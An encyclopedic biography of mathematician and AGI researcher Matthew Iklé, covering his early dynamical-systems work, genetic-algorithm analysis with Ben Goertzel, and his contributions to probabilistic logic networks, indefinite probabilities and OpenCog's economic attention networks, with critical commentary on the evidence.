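# Matthew Iklé: mathematician and researcher in artificial general intelligence

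## Mathematical training, Adams State and first work in AI

Matthew Iklé is an American mathematician who works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across at least the range of tasks that people can. He taught for more than twenty years at Adams State, a small public college, now a university, in Alamosa, Colorado. He later became Chief Science Officer of SingularityNET and TrueAGI. Readers mostly see his name alongside Ben Goertzel's, on a 2008 book about uncertain reasoning, many joint papers, and several volumes of the annual AGI conference proceedings that the two edited together.

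Goertzel also trained as a mathematician, and has spent most of his career since 1997 starting AI ventures. From 2001 he ran Novamente, a company that built a reasoning system of the same name. OpenCog, an open-source AGI project launched in 2008, has a design that overlaps with Novamente's, with several reasoning and learning methods sharing a store of knowledge. Since 2017 Goertzel has led SingularityNET, which runs a blockchain-based marketplace for AI services and funds AGI research.

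The fullest account of Iklé's early years is *Dr. Matthew O. Iklé*, a short biography on the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival. The biography is undated, but it was probably written between about 2008 and 2012, because it lists the 2008 book and calls him an associate professor at Adams State College, which became a university in 2012.

### Colliding clusters

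Iklé earned a BA in mathematics from Reed College in Oregon in 1982. His undergraduate thesis, "Collisions and Collapse: Qualitative Results for the n-Body Problem", was about the problem of predicting how several masses move under one another's gravity. There is no practical general formula for three or more masses, so mathematicians look for qualitative results, such as whether bodies must collide or a whole system can collapse to a point.

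Iklé then earned an MA (1989) and a PhD (1993) at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The university's alumni page, *Matthew Iklé*, lists Marshall Slemrod as his adviser and complex dynamical systems as his speciality. Neither biography covers the seven years between his first two degrees.

His doctoral thesis was "Exact Solutions to a Discrete Velocity Model for Coagulation-Fragmentation". Coagulation is the merging of small clusters of particles into larger ones, and fragmentation is the breaking of clusters into smaller pieces. Coagulation happens in polymers and aerosols and in the formation of planets and galaxies (van Roessel, *Some Exact Solutions to the Coagulation Equation with Product Kernel*).

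Physicists usually describe a gas with the Boltzmann equation, which tracks how many particles have each velocity at each place and time. Because a particle can have any velocity, the equation's collision term is an integral over every velocity a collision partner might have, which makes the equation very hard to solve. A discrete velocity model allows particles only a few fixed velocities. This replaces the integral with a short sum and the single equation with a small set of equations, one for each velocity.

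Iklé started from the Broadwell model, which has six velocities of equal speed c, one in each direction along three axes. If the gas varies only along the x axis, and the four sideways velocities are equally common, three densities are enough:

∂f₊/∂t + c ∂f₊/∂x = k(f₀² − f₊f₋)

∂f₋/∂t − c ∂f₋/∂x = k(f₀² − f₊f₋)

∂f₀/∂t = ½k(f₊f₋ − f₀²)

Here f₊ and f₋ are the densities of right-moving and left-moving particles, f₀ is the density at each sideways velocity, and k sets the collision rate. The product f₊f₋ represents head-on collisions along the x axis, which remove particles from the two streams, and f₀² represents the sideways collisions that return particles to those streams.

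In Broadwell's model, particles only bounce off each other. In *Exact (1+1)-Dimensional Solutions to a Discrete Velocity Model for Coagulation-Fragmentation*, Iklé (1994) proposed a family of models that also allow inelastic collisions, in which some energy of motion is lost, as it must be when particles stick together. The article has almost the same title as his thesis and is the best published guide to it. For the simplest model in the family, Iklé used the computer algebra programs Mathematica and Maple to find an exact solution with four free parameters. The "(1+1)" in the title stands for one dimension of space and one of time.

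An exact solution is a formula that satisfies the equations at every point, whereas a simulation gives only approximate numbers. Each choice of the four parameters gives a different flow, and anyone writing a simulation can measure its error directly by running it on one of these flows. But the formula only fits starting conditions that belong to this family of flows, and most do not.

A formula can also satisfy the equations but be physically useless if it makes a density negative somewhere. Cornille and Iklé (1995), in *Positive similarity solutions for a discrete velocity boltzman coagulation-fragmentation model*, studied solutions that avoid this. In a similarity solution, position and time appear only in a single combination, such as x − st for a wave travelling at speed s, which turns partial differential equations into easier ordinary ones. Iklé's adviser meanwhile studied a related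 model by computer. Slemrod, Qi and colleagues (1995), in *A discrete velocity coagulation‐fragmentation model*, gave clusters seven fixed momenta, let them gain or lose particles according to the established Becker–Döring equations, and ran numerical experiments on evaporation and condensation.

Research on the wider subject continues. In *Generating functions for aggregation and fragmentation*, Matveev (2026) reviews a technique for finding exact solutions by encoding the counts of clusters of every size in a single function. Iklé's last known paper on the subject dates from 1995.

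### Genetic algorithms and Goertzel

The paper with Cornille gives Iklé's address as the mathematics department of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, a post that his biographies leave out. Goertzel's curriculum vitae also places him in Las Vegas, as an assistant professor of mathematics from 1989 to 1993. The department is therefore the most likely link between the two men, though neither man's biography mentions a meeting there. Goertzel moved to New Zealand in 1994 and then to Perth, Australia, and by that time they were writing together.

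Their subject was the genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. It starts with a population of N candidate answers, each a string of M zeros and ones, and a fitness function that scores every string. The algorithm picks parents with probability proportional to their fitness, cuts two of them at a random point and joins the front of one to the back of the other (crossover). It may also occasionally flip a bit (mutation). The children then replace the parents, and the process repeats.

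Such an algorithm converges, in the strict sense, if the population eventually consists only of copies of the best string. A finite population cannot guarantee this, because chance can permanently eliminate a good string when there is no mutation, and mutation keeps introducing errors even after every string is optimal. Rudolph proved in *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms* that the standard algorithm with mutation never converges to the optimum, whatever the starting population or the problem, but that versions which always keep their best string do converge.

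As the population grows, luck matters less, and the share of each string in the next generation comes close to its expected value. Write pᵢ for the share of string i, Aᵢ for its fitness, and P(k,l→i) for the probability that crossing k with l produces i. The expected share of i in the next generation is then

Φᵢ(p) = Σₖ,ₗ pₖ pₗ Aₖ Aₗ P(k,l→i) / (Σᵣ pᵣ Aᵣ)²

Applying Φ repeatedly gives a deterministic process, which Goertzel's *From Complexity to Creativity* (1997) introduces as the iterated mean genetic algorithm (IMGA). For any fixed number of generations, a large enough population will almost certainly stay as close to the IMGA as one likes.

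Since Φ is a smooth function, calculus applies to it. Take a population made entirely of the best string m, and add a trace of some other string i. Whether the trace dies out depends on the eigenvalue

λᵢ = (Aᵢ/Aₘ) · d(i,m)

where d(i,m) = P(m,i→i) + P(i,m→i) measures how well i survives being crossed with m. Strings similar to m have a high d and very different strings a low one. With no mutation and a single best string, every eigenvalue is below 1, so all such traces fade and the population returns to pure m. Mathematicians call a state like this an attractor.

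The formula also shows that the process slows down when i differs from m in just one bit, because crossing them can only give back i or m, so d is exactly 1. A neighbour with 99% of the best fitness then loses about 1% of its share per generation, and that share takes about 69 generations to halve.

The theorem covers only populations that are already near the optimum, so it doesn't prove that genetic algorithms with large populations find the best answer. If an inferior string takes the place of m, the eigenvalues there can also all be below 1, because a few copies of a fitter string have to mate with the majority and vanish if crossover usually breaks them up. The IMGA can therefore settle on an inferior answer. Convergence of the IMGA also doesn't establish convergence of a real population, because the approximation holds only for a number of generations chosen in advance, while convergence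 concerns the long run.

A further result was about speed. For crossover at a single random cut, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives of Φ (with one redundant share removed, since the shares add up to 1) is

det = c · (product of all Aᵢ) / (Σ pᵢAᵢ)^K

where K = 2^M is the number of possible strings and c depends only on their length. The determinant measures how far one generation stretches or squeezes a small region of possible populations. The current population affects it only through average fitness, and as fitness rises the determinant falls. In *From Complexity to Creativity*, Goertzel interprets this as a search that narrows as it improves, fast at first and slower later, like the learning curves of people and animals. Mutation merely multiplies the determinant by a constant, and Goertzel concludes that an evolutionary model of the mind needs crossover. He calls the parallel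 with learning suggestive and far from conclusive. Even that seems generous, since a change in volume is a poor guide to how fast a population is approaching the best string.

Iklé worked on the determinant with Goertzel and others. According to *From Complexity to Creativity*, it first appeared in an appendix to a 1993 book by Goertzel and Ananda, and then in a paper by Goertzel, Ananda and Iklé for a 1994 Australian conference on complex systems, whose proceedings are dated 1995. Goertzel admits that both versions contained calculation errors. A corrected version followed at a 1995 conference in Perth, and a 1996 paper by Bachman, Goertzel and Iklé gives the details.

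Iklé's part in the convergence theorem is more doubtful. The Lifeboat Foundation biography lists the Perth conference paper as one that Iklé co-wrote. But the bibliographic record of Goertzel (1995), *A convergence theorem for the simple GA with population size tending to infinity*, names Goertzel as the only author, as does his curriculum vitae, and in the 1997 book he describes the proof as his own. On that evidence, the theorem is Goertzel's. The biography also credits Iklé with co-writing *On the Dynamics of Genetic Algorithms (and Other Evolving Systems)*, but gives no year. This may be the 1994 conference paper, though this is unconfirmed.

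Still, these papers are the two men's earliest known work together. The computer science bibliography dblp, on its page *Matthew Iklé*, lists nothing by them before 2006, so relying on it would date the start of their collaboration more than ten years too late.

By 1997, Goertzel and Iklé had moved from analysing genetic algorithms to programming the Simple Evolving Ecology model, according to Goertzel's *From Complexity to Creativity*. The model spreads a genetic algorithm over a network, with a separate population at each point. Individuals that do badly can move to a neighbouring point, and an individual's fitness depends partly on how well it fits in with those around it. Goertzel thought that evolution and ecology together, but not evolution alone, could serve as a minimal computational model of mind. The experiments had only just begun, and he gives only a first impression of the results.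 This is Iklé's first recorded work on a model of general intelligence.

### Webmind

Goertzel left academia in 1997 to become chief technology officer of Webmind, a New York company originally called Intelligenesis. According to his curriculum vitae, Webmind had more than 80 scientists and engineers, $21 million from investors, and products that sorted texts or used them to predict markets. The company also did research on AGI.

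Iklé led Webmind's Cognitive Dynamics Group. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, the group's job was to analyse mathematically how the company's AI system, which ran across many machines, behaved. He simulated and modelled the spread of activity through the system, the scheduling of its processes and the "brokering" of attention among its parts. He also worked on normalising the strength of links and on signals that inhibit activity. Activity spreading through a network can surge or die out, and predicting which will happen is a natural problem for a specialist in dynamical systems. He returned to these concerns in his later work on attention for OpenCog.

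Iklé probably worked at Webmind sometime between 1997 and 2001, judging by Goertzel's own time there, but his exact dates are unknown. He was already at Adams State by then, and it is unclear whether he took leave or did both jobs at once.

### Adams State

No appointment notice has come to light, but a staff ceremony gives the approximate year. On 27 April 2016 Adams State University honoured Iklé, by then professor of mathematics, for twenty years of service, which puts his arrival around 1996. (The report of the ceremony omits the year. It names two professors who were about to retire, and the Adams State University trustees approved emeritus status for the same two at the end of the spring 2016 semester.)

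He may also have lectured at the University of Texas at El Paso, according to *Matt Ikle*, a profile on The Org, a website of company organisation charts. The lectureship is plausible, but the profile gives no dates for it and gives inconsistent titles for his job at SingularityNET.

The date of his promotion to full professor is missing too, but it falls between the undated Lifeboat biography and late 2015, when Adams State University's *Robotics grant will fund ASU summer internships* used the title. The article shows how closely his teaching and his AGI research had become linked. He had spent four months of a sabbatical that spring at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, working on OpenCog with Goertzel and Gino Yu. The US Army Research Office had now awarded $501,159 over three years for student research in AI and in "social and emotional" robotics, through a programme for historically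 black colleges and minority-serving institutions. Iklé directed the project with his colleagues Comfort Cover and George Sellman. Four interns each summer were to work on robot vision, reasoning under uncertainty and the allocation of attention, at $15 an hour for eight weeks. The article also credits him with twenty years of robotics research, which is hard to reconcile with his known papers from the mid-1990s.

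A smaller Army grant of $6,055 paid for two high school apprentices in the summer of 2018. Iklé said in *Adams State awarded grant for high school apprenticeships* that the aim was for robots to "focus attention on those aspects of the environment likely to be useful" for their goals. *You smile and Einstein smiles back*, also from Adams State University, describes how the students worked in the project's final year with a robot head modelled on Einstein that copied the programmer's expression. That article lists Iklé as a professor of computer science, while the apprenticeship notice lists him as a professor of mathematics.

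In 2018, Hong Liu, J. Michael Spector and Iklé published "Computer technologies for model-based collaborative learning" in the journal *Computer Applications in Engineering Education*. In model-based learning, students generally learn about a system by building or running a model of it, here in groups. The paper reports "initial findings", according to its subtitle. It is the only co-written paper on dblp's list without Goertzel as an author, and one of two journal articles there.

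The date Iklé left Adams State is unknown. He was still directing the apprenticeships in the summer of 2018, and the Alamosa News article *Ortiz honored for 40 years of service to Adams State* does not include him among that year's retirees. A more recent Adams State staff page does not list him among the mathematics faculty or the emeritus professors.

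## Probabilistic logic at Novamente, 2006 to 2011

Suppose a machine has seen 8 out of 10 swans fly, and 800 out of 1,000 geese. Its best estimate is 80% for both, but ten more birds could move the estimate for swans anywhere between 40% and 90%, and would barely change the one for geese. A reasoning system has to combine many uncertain statements like these, and a single probability for each one doesn't show how much evidence is behind it.

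Novamente used probabilistic logic networks (PLN), a system of inference rules that attach probabilities, and measures of confidence in them, to logical statements. Goertzel (2021) writes that he was the company's chief executive and chief scientist until 2011. Iklé worked there while holding his post at Adams State. According to his Lifeboat Foundation biography, he created the "indefinite probabilities" on which PLN rests and developed tools for measuring the weight of evidence. He also developed and tested statistical and pattern-recognition techniques for Kuvera, Novamente's market prediction product. The biography gives no results for Kuvera, so it is unclear whether his techniques improved its predictions.

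The fullest account of PLN is the 2008 book *Probabilistic Logic Networks*, which Iklé wrote with Goertzel, Izabela Freire Goertzel and Ari Heljakka. The book traces PLN to a collaboration with Pei Wang, a computer scientist who had built his own reasoning system. It also lists Jeff Pressing, a psychologist and musician who died in 2002, as co-author of the chapter containing PLN's main rules. Some of that chapter must therefore date from 2002 or earlier, and there is no good reason to credit the rules to Iklé in particular.

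His claim to credit for indefinite probabilities is stronger. The biography supports it, as does a 2007 paper in which he and Goertzel describe the idea as one they had defined together. Iklé was then first author of a 2008 paper extending the idea, and sole author of *Probabilistic Logic Networks in a Nutshell* (Iklé, 2011), a nine-page summary of the whole system for a conference in Dayton, Ohio, on managing uncertain information. Most likely, he did much of the mathematics and Goertzel had a share in the idea.

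### The deduction rule

PLN's basic step is the old syllogism: gulls are birds, birds fly, so gulls fly. Write P(B|A) for the share of As that are Bs. The rule for getting from A to C by way of B is

P(C|A) = P(B|A)·P(C|B) + (1 − P(B|A))·r

where r is the share of things outside B that are Cs:

r = (P(C) − P(B)·P(C|B)) / (1 − P(B))

A hypothetical zoo has 1,000 animals, of which 200 are birds (P(B) = 0.2) and 300 can fly (P(C) = 0.3). Ninety percent of the birds can fly. In one enclosure, A, 80% of the animals are birds. What share of the animals in A can fly?

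The birds contribute 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For the second term, 180 of the 300 fliers are birds, so 120 of the 800 animals that aren't birds can fly, which is 15%. The non-birds therefore contribute 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, and the answer is 0.75.

This assumes that birds in the enclosure are as likely to fly as birds elsewhere in the zoo, and likewise for the other animals. Formally, A and C are independent both inside B and outside it. Goertzel and colleagues defend the assumption with a theorem. Averaging P(C|A) over all possible choices of sets A, B and C that fit the given numbers gives exactly the value in the formula, so the rule is right on average if every arrangement is equally likely.

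But zookeepers don't place animals at random. Suppose the enclosure holds 25 animals (P(A) = 0.025), consisting of all 20 of the zoo's flightless birds and 5 tortoises. All four inputs are unchanged, but the true P(C|A) is 0. The formula doesn't include P(A), even though P(A) limits how wrong the answer can be. If the enclosure held 200 animals with the same share of birds, 160 would be birds and at most 20 of those could be flightless, so at least 70% of the animals would fly.

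The authors call this form of deduction "flawed", but they worried mainly about the opposite error, an estimate that is too low. Useful categories tend to group similar things, so two categories that overlap at all usually overlap by more than chance would suggest. To correct for this, they treat each category as an arc on a circle. If two arcs each cover 10% of the circle and are known to overlap, they share on average 5% of the circle, whereas independence would give 1%. This correction raises estimates, so it wouldn't help in the zoo example. Direct information about the overlap of all three categories would help, and PLN can use it in the formula in place of the independence assumption.

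The deduction formula also covers two weaker kinds of inference when combined with Bayes' rule, which turns P(B|A) into P(A|B). Induction infers "birds fly" from "gulls are birds" and "gulls fly". Abduction infers "gulls are birds" from "gulls fly" and "birds fly". Wang's system has a separate rule and formula for each.

### Indefinite probabilities

The deduction formula takes single numbers, so it can't distinguish the swans from the geese. The statistician Peter Walley had proposed using intervals instead. If m out of n observations were positive and k more are to come, Walley's interval runs from m/(n+k) to (m+k)/(n+k). With k = 10, the interval is 0.40 to 0.90 for the swans and about 0.79 to 0.80 for the geese.

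These limits allow for the worst case at every step of reasoning, so after a few steps the interval often stretches nearly from 0 to 1, which makes it useless. Bayesian statisticians avoid this with credible intervals, which contain the unknown quantity with a stated probability, such as 90%, and leave out the unlikely extremes.

An indefinite probability combines the two ideas. It has the form ([L, U], b, k) and means that, after k more pieces of evidence, the estimated probability will lie between L and U with probability b. With b = 1 it is essentially Walley's interval. The book explains b through a bet. One gambler sets odds on the next event after seeing k new observations. A second gambler, who has not seen those observations, bets on whether the odds will fall between L and U, and b is the probability the second gambler assigns to their falling in that range.

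To carry indefinite probabilities through a rule, the program uses random sampling:

1. For each premise, it finds a distribution somewhat wider than [L, U], with a share b of its total inside the interval.
2. It draws many values from that distribution. Each value becomes the average of a further distribution, from which the program draws again. It then applies the rule to each set of draws.
3. It averages the answers for each value from the first round of draws, and reports an interval containing a share b of those averages.

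In a simplified version of the calculation, if P(B|A) in the zoo example could be anything from 0.7 to 0.9 and the other inputs stay fixed, the answer ranges from 0.675 to 0.825. The real procedure varies all the premises at once and drops the extremes.

Other systems, and some of PLN's own rules, need a simpler pair of numbers: a strength s, which is the best estimate, and a count n, which is the amount of evidence behind it. Goertzel and Iklé (2007), in *Assessing the Weight of Evidence Implicit in an Indefinite Probability*, showed how to convert one form into the other by treating observations like tosses of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. Suppose x out of n tosses were heads, and every bias was equally likely at the start. The book gives the chance of X heads in the next k tosses as

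P(X) = (n+1)/(n+k+1) · C(n,x) · C(k,X) / C(n+k, x+X)

where C(n,x) is the number of ways to choose x things from n. This gives the spread of future estimates for any n. To go the other way, the program tries different values of n until the spread matches the interval.

For example, with b = 0.9 and k = 20, the interval [0.1, 0.2] converts to about 57 observations and [0.3, 0.7] to 6.5. If these are two estimates of the same thing, PLN merges them by averaging their distributions in proportion to the counts. The result is [0.136, 0.233], much closer to the better-supported estimate. The merged count, about 53, is lower than 57 because the two estimates disagree.

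None of this yet covered quantifiers, which are words like "all" and "some". They are hard to handle for a system that learns from experience, since no number of observed black ravens proves that all ravens are black. In *Probabilistic Quantifier Logic for General Intelligence*, Iklé and Goertzel (2008) gave a procedure for carrying indefinite probabilities through "all", "some" and vaguer expressions such as "few", "a lot" and "hardly any". The book has a chapter on the same subject.

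### Tests in the book

Most of the tests in the book are small worked examples. In the most detailed one there are 100 rats, 10 of them blue, and 110 gerbils. An observer has seen the colour of only 10 gerbils, and 5 were blue. How likely is a random blue rodent to be a gerbil? If half of all the gerbils are blue, the answer is 55/65, or about 0.85. A June 2008 draft of the book gives these ranges:

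| Method | Range |
|---|---|
| Indefinite probabilities, premises at b = 0.90 | 0.716 to 0.911 |
| Indefinite probabilities, premises at b = 0.95 | 0.754 to 0.896 |
| Standard Bayesian calculation | 0.825 to 0.863 |
| Walley's method, k = 10 | 0.430 to 0.885 |

The first three rows are 90% intervals. The decimals for Walley's range are probably close to right, because his formula with ten observations gives roughly 0.42 to 0.92. The draft also prints the range as a pair of fractions equal to 0.805 and 0.850, which would make his the much narrower method.

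Goertzel and colleagues argue that the standard Bayesian approach doesn't fully account for uncertainty in the premises, and that Walley's approach gives intervals too wide to use. The comparison is unfair to the Bayesians. The Bayesian row is based on the assumption that every way of colouring the 100 unseen gerbils is equally likely, as if a fair coin were tossed for each. This makes it almost certain, before anyone looks at a gerbil, that about half are blue. A Bayesian could just as well assume that every *proportion* of blue gerbils is equally likely. The 90% interval would then be about 0.76 to 0.89, nearly the same as the indefinite one.

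The authors also tested deduction with premises of varying precision. They kept the estimate of P(C) at 0.59 and narrowed its interval from [0.44, 0.74] to [0.54, 0.64]. As one would expect from a sensible method, the conclusion's interval also narrowed, from [0.435, 0.687] to [0.524, 0.613], and its evidence count rose from about 12 to 43. In the draft's last case, the premise's interval narrowed again, to [0.58, 0.60], but the conclusion's widened to [0.413, 0.676]. This may be a copying error, because the same interval appears in the last row of another table.

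Results were less precise for the other classic form of deduction, "if A then B; A; therefore B". With P(A) between about 0.43 and 0.52, and P(B|A) between 0.31 and 0.51, the interval for P(B) ran from 0.18 to 0.74. The premises don't specify how often B happens without A, so a wide interval is appropriate.

Two tests are relevant to the independence assumption. In the first, the authors used a large collection of newspaper articles and treated each word as the set of sentences containing it. They calculated how many sentences there would have to be for the assumption to hold exactly outside B, and averaged this number over a few hundred sets of three words. The average was within 20,000 of the true total of about 650,000. So the assumption held fairly well on average in real text, although large errors for particular words could have cancelled out.

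The second test used 1,000 small networks, each with three linked statements about random sets. The statements had an average probability of about 0.3. Repeated rounds of inference moved each network's three probabilities a combined distance of only about 0.075 from their true values. But this was an easy test, because independence holds on average for random sets.

Long chains of reasoning are harder, because errors can grow at each step. If every step doubles the error, a number accurate to ten binary digits is worthless after ten steps. The draft's example of a growing error uses P(B) = 0.5, P(C) = 0.25 and P(C|B) = 1. These values are impossible together, because C can't be rarer than B if every B is a C. With consistent inputs, an error in P(B|A) never grows in a deduction, but an error in P(C) can, because the formula multiplies it by (1 − P(B|A))/(1 − P(B)). If P(B|A) = 0.5 and P(B)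 = 0.9, the error becomes five times as large.

The authors also applied PLN to statements that a language program had extracted from biomedical abstracts, combining them into conclusions that no single abstract contained. In a simulated world, PLN learned to play "fetch" from simple rewards. They describe this work as early-stage and give no success rates. Their biggest practical difficulty was deciding which inferences to make, since the number of possible chains grows too fast to explore them all. Later experiments at OpenCog used the system's attention mechanism to guide PLN.

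### Pei Wang's objection

Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) shares much of PLN's structure, but Wang rejects probability as its foundation. *Measurements of Uncertainty* sets out his case. A reasoning system can calculate a frequency, such as 8 out of 10, from the evidence it has met so far. A probability, as Wang uses the word, is the limit that this frequency approaches as evidence accumulates. The system can't tell from the frequency alone what that limit is, or even whether it exists. Statisticians handle this problem by making assumptions about where their data come from, but Wang argues that a system with limited knowledge and resources can't justify those assumptions.

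NARS therefore gives each statement a frequency and a confidence. The confidence is n/(n+k), where n is the amount of evidence so far and k is a fixed amount of future evidence. With k = 10, the statement about swans has a confidence of 0.5 and the one about geese 0.99. High confidence means only that new evidence won't change the frequency much, not that the frequency is close to some true probability.

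Goertzel and colleagues agree with Wang that a single probability is not enough, and that standard Bayesian methods have no generally workable way of handling uncertainty about a probability. But they see this as a reason to extend probability theory, and rely on a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox. Cox started from a few common-sense conditions on any measure of plausibility. For instance, the plausibility of a statement should determine that of its opposite, and the order in which evidence arrives shouldn't matter. He showed that any measure that meets these conditions is ordinary probability on a different scale.

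The theorem is a weaker reply than it looks. Real machines can't be perfectly consistent, as the authors concede. They suggest that a mostly consistent measure would have to resemble probability, but leave the argument for another paper. It is also hard to apply the theorem to NARS at all. A later version by Michael Hardy, which the book also cites, requires that of any two plausibilities, one is at least as great as the other. Wang's pairs of numbers have no obvious order. For example, it isn't clear whether a frequency of 0.9 from ten observations is more or less plausible than 0.8 from a thousand. A defender of NARS can therefore reject the condition.

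Wang's complaint about assumptions applies to PLN. The coin-toss model behind its evidence counts assumes a fixed underlying probability, and its sampling procedure assumes particular shapes for its distributions. The authors call these assumptions heuristic and say that they have worked in practice. The assumptions give PLN shorter intervals. Wang's two numbers can also be written as an interval. For the swans, it is 0.40 to 0.90, the same as Walley's, and only an assumption about which futures are more likely can justify narrowing it. Goertzel and colleagues say the test of each formalism is how useful it is inside a working AGI system, and they don't claim that theirs is objectively better than Wang's.

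## Research for OpenCog and SingularityNET

Choosing inferences is especially hard for PLN when the knowledge store is large. A store of a million concepts, each linked to 100 others, contains 10 billion chains of two links and a trillion chains of three, and each further link multiplies the number by 100. Nearly all of these chains are useless, so a system with limited time has to pick out the few worth following. If its memory is limited, it also has to choose what to keep.

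OpenCog makes both choices with economic attention networks (ECAN), which pass units of importance between the atoms in its knowledge store. Iklé was first author, with Pitt and colleagues, of an early paper on the method, *Economic Attention Networks* (2009). *Economic Attention Networks* calls limits of time and memory the crux of AGI, and cites Marcus Hutter's mathematical result that very simple programs could be arbitrarily intelligent given enough computing power.

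### How ECAN works

Each atom has two numbers. Its short-term importance (STI) governs how much processing it gets, and its long-term importance (LTI) governs whether it stays in memory. The designers treat the two as separate currencies, each with a fixed total supply that a central bank changes only in unusual cases. The main steps are:

1. When another process, such as PLN, finds an atom useful, the bank pays the atom wages in both currencies.
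2. Atoms pay rent to the bank. The rent on STI rises with the logarithm of an atom's STI, and atoms with less than a twentieth of the recent maximum pay nothing.
3. The program strengthens the links between atoms that are important at the same time.
4. It forgets a fixed percentage of the items with the lowest LTI.
5. Atoms pass some of their importance along their links.

The atoms with the highest STI make up the "attentional focus", and PLN gives them priority when it chooses its next premise. The weight of a link from A to B is the probability that B is in the focus when A is.

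Suppose the atom "gull" has 100 units of STI and can pass on at most 20% of them per cycle. Its links to "bird" and "beach" have weights of 0.6 and 0.2. These add up to 0.8, four times the limit, so the program divides both by four. "Bird" receives 15 units, "beach" receives 5 and "gull" keeps 80. If "bird" and "beach" had 10 units each beforehand, they now have 25 and 15, so only "bird" has reached the 20 units needed to enter the focus.

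The total amount of attention stays the same, so atoms compete for it, and one can gain attention only if another loses it. In most neural networks, by contrast, activity can grow or die away everywhere at once.

In the 2009 paper, Iklé and his colleagues mostly studied ECAN as a memory that recalls a whole pattern from a noisy version of it. They compared it with a Hopfield network, a classic neural network for the same task. With equal numbers of nodes and links, the two could store about the same number of patterns, but only if each pattern was small enough to fit in ECAN's focus. They left the detailed figures for a later paper.

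They also offer a proof that ECAN settles into a stable state under suitable settings, the kind of question Iklé had trained in. The proof has a gap because it treats the probability that an atom will pass on importance as the atom's new STI. This leaves out the exchange between atoms, which is the hard part. A second version of the equations adds taxes and welfare payments to push the network towards a state where no atom makes a profit or a loss, but the paper only outlines the proof for this version.

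### Training the links

Hebbian learning strengthens links between atoms that are active together. In *Nonlinear-Dynamical Attention Allocation via Information Geometry* (2011), Iklé and Goertzel tried a more deliberate method, the "natural gradient".

Ordinary gradient training measures how the error changes with each weight, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. *The Natural Gradient by Analogy to Signal Whitening* (2012) explains that this direction depends on the scale of each weight, an arbitrary choice that can dominate the learning. Suppose a network has two weights, each controlling a separate output, and the error is the sum of the two squared output errors. If a change in the first weight affects its output ten times as much as the same change in the second, the slope of the error is a hundred times as sensitive to the first weight.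 Steps then have to be tiny to avoid overshooting on the first weight, so the second covers less than 2% of the remaining distance to its best value each time.

The natural gradient measures a step by how much it changes the network's behaviour. In this example it divides the slope for the first weight by 100, so both weights can move at full speed. Amari, who developed the method, showed in *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning* that it gives the true steepest direction when the space of weights has this kind of structure.

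Iklé and Goertzel extended the method to networks with feedback loops, including ECAN, and reported a "dramatic improvement" over the Hebbian approach on small examples. Size is a serious obstacle because the full method needs a table with a row and a column for every weight. A network of 100 atoms can have 9,900 one-way links, which would require a table with about 98 million entries. Iklé and Goertzel expected graphics processors and methods that skip empty entries to make realistic networks feasible, but left that for future work.

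### Does attention help reasoning?

The natural test is to run PLN with and without ECAN. Harrigan, Goertzel and colleagues (2014), in *Guiding Probabilistic Logical Inference with Nonlinear Dynamical Attention Allocation*, used two standard problems for Markov logic networks, a rival method that attaches weights to logical rules. In the first, called "smokes", the program estimates who has cancer from a handful of facts about smoking and friendship:

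| Person | PLN | Markov logic |
|---|---|---|
| Edward | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Anna | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Bob | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Frank | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The rankings agree, except that PLN tied Bob and Frank. PLN gave every answer the maximum confidence of 1, so the example barely involved the uncertainty that Iklé's indefinite probabilities were designed to express.

The second problem was to sort research papers into subjects, using 430,000 pieces of evidence about authors and citations. People agree on the right category 72% of the time, and Markov logic scores roughly 66%. Harrigan and colleagues call PLN's performance adequate but give no score.

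ECAN was "not of much use" on either problem. They explained that both problems contained little irrelevant information for attention to filter out. Goertzel, Belachew and colleagues (2016) tested this explanation in *Controlling combinatorial explosion in inference via synergy with nonlinear-dynamical attention allocation* by adding irrelevant people to the smokes problem. Iklé co-authored both papers.

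The new people came in groups of one random smoker and five associates. PLN favoured premises with high STI, and its surprising conclusions got more STI, which then spread to related atoms. "Bob smokes" is surprising, for instance, if Bob is much more likely to smoke than the average person in the store. The formula for scoring surprise, d × 10ᵈ, exaggerated large surprises. Here d is the distance between the two probability distributions, so a distance of 0.5 scored about 12.6 times as high as a distance of 0.1.

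As the amount of irrelevant material grew, the average number of cycles PLN needed to reach the right answers with ECAN stayed in roughly the same range over 100 runs, though the results were "a bit erratic". Without ECAN, PLN failed to find the answers once there was an appreciable amount of irrelevant material.

This is decent evidence that some guidance is better than none. But the team designed the problem to suit ECAN, gave the irrelevant smoking statements a low strength of 0.2, and made two changes to ECAN during the work, including capping the focus at 30 atoms. They also didn't test a simpler rule, such as favouring surprising conclusions without spreading importance to their neighbours, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from ECAN's economy. The puzzle was also only about a few people who smoke, and Goertzel and colleagues call it a "toy".

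### Measuring Phi

ECAN also records what the system attends to over time. In summer 2018 Iklé, his colleagues and the students on his Army-funded project at Adams State analysed such records. Iklé, Goertzel and colleagues reported the results in *Using Tononi Phi to Measure Consciousness of a Cognitive System* (2018) and presented them at a symposium on conscious AI in 2019.

Phi comes from integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004. It is meant to measure how much information a system holds as a whole, beyond what its parts hold separately. Phi is the amount of information lost when the system is divided in the way that loses the least. Tononi proposes that the higher a system's Phi, the more conscious it is.

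Even 30 elements can be split into two groups in more than 500 million ways, so the team used a faster approximate search. The physicist Max Tegmark had counted at least 420 ways of defining the measure, and the team had to pick one.

In the first experiment, OpenCog read short articles about insects and then about poisons. "Insecticide" entered the attentional focus, as the team had hoped, and Phi jumped when it did. They calculated Phi from just three concepts, "insect", "poison" and "insecticide". In the second experiment, OpenCog controlled Sophia, a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics, while the robot led a person through part of a guided meditation. Thousands of atoms passed through the focus, and the team condensed their records into three signals. Phi was higher during conversation and lower while Sophia watched the person meditate or breathe deeply.

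Neither result requires consciousness. An inactive concept can't interact with the other two, so a measure of interaction will tend to rise when it becomes active. Likewise, a dialogue program has less to process when nobody is talking. The team didn't report comparisons with scrambled data or simpler measures of activity, which might have ruled out such explanations. Their method of condensing the records also looks for signals that are as independent as possible, which makes it a poor fit for measuring how strongly the parts depend on each other.

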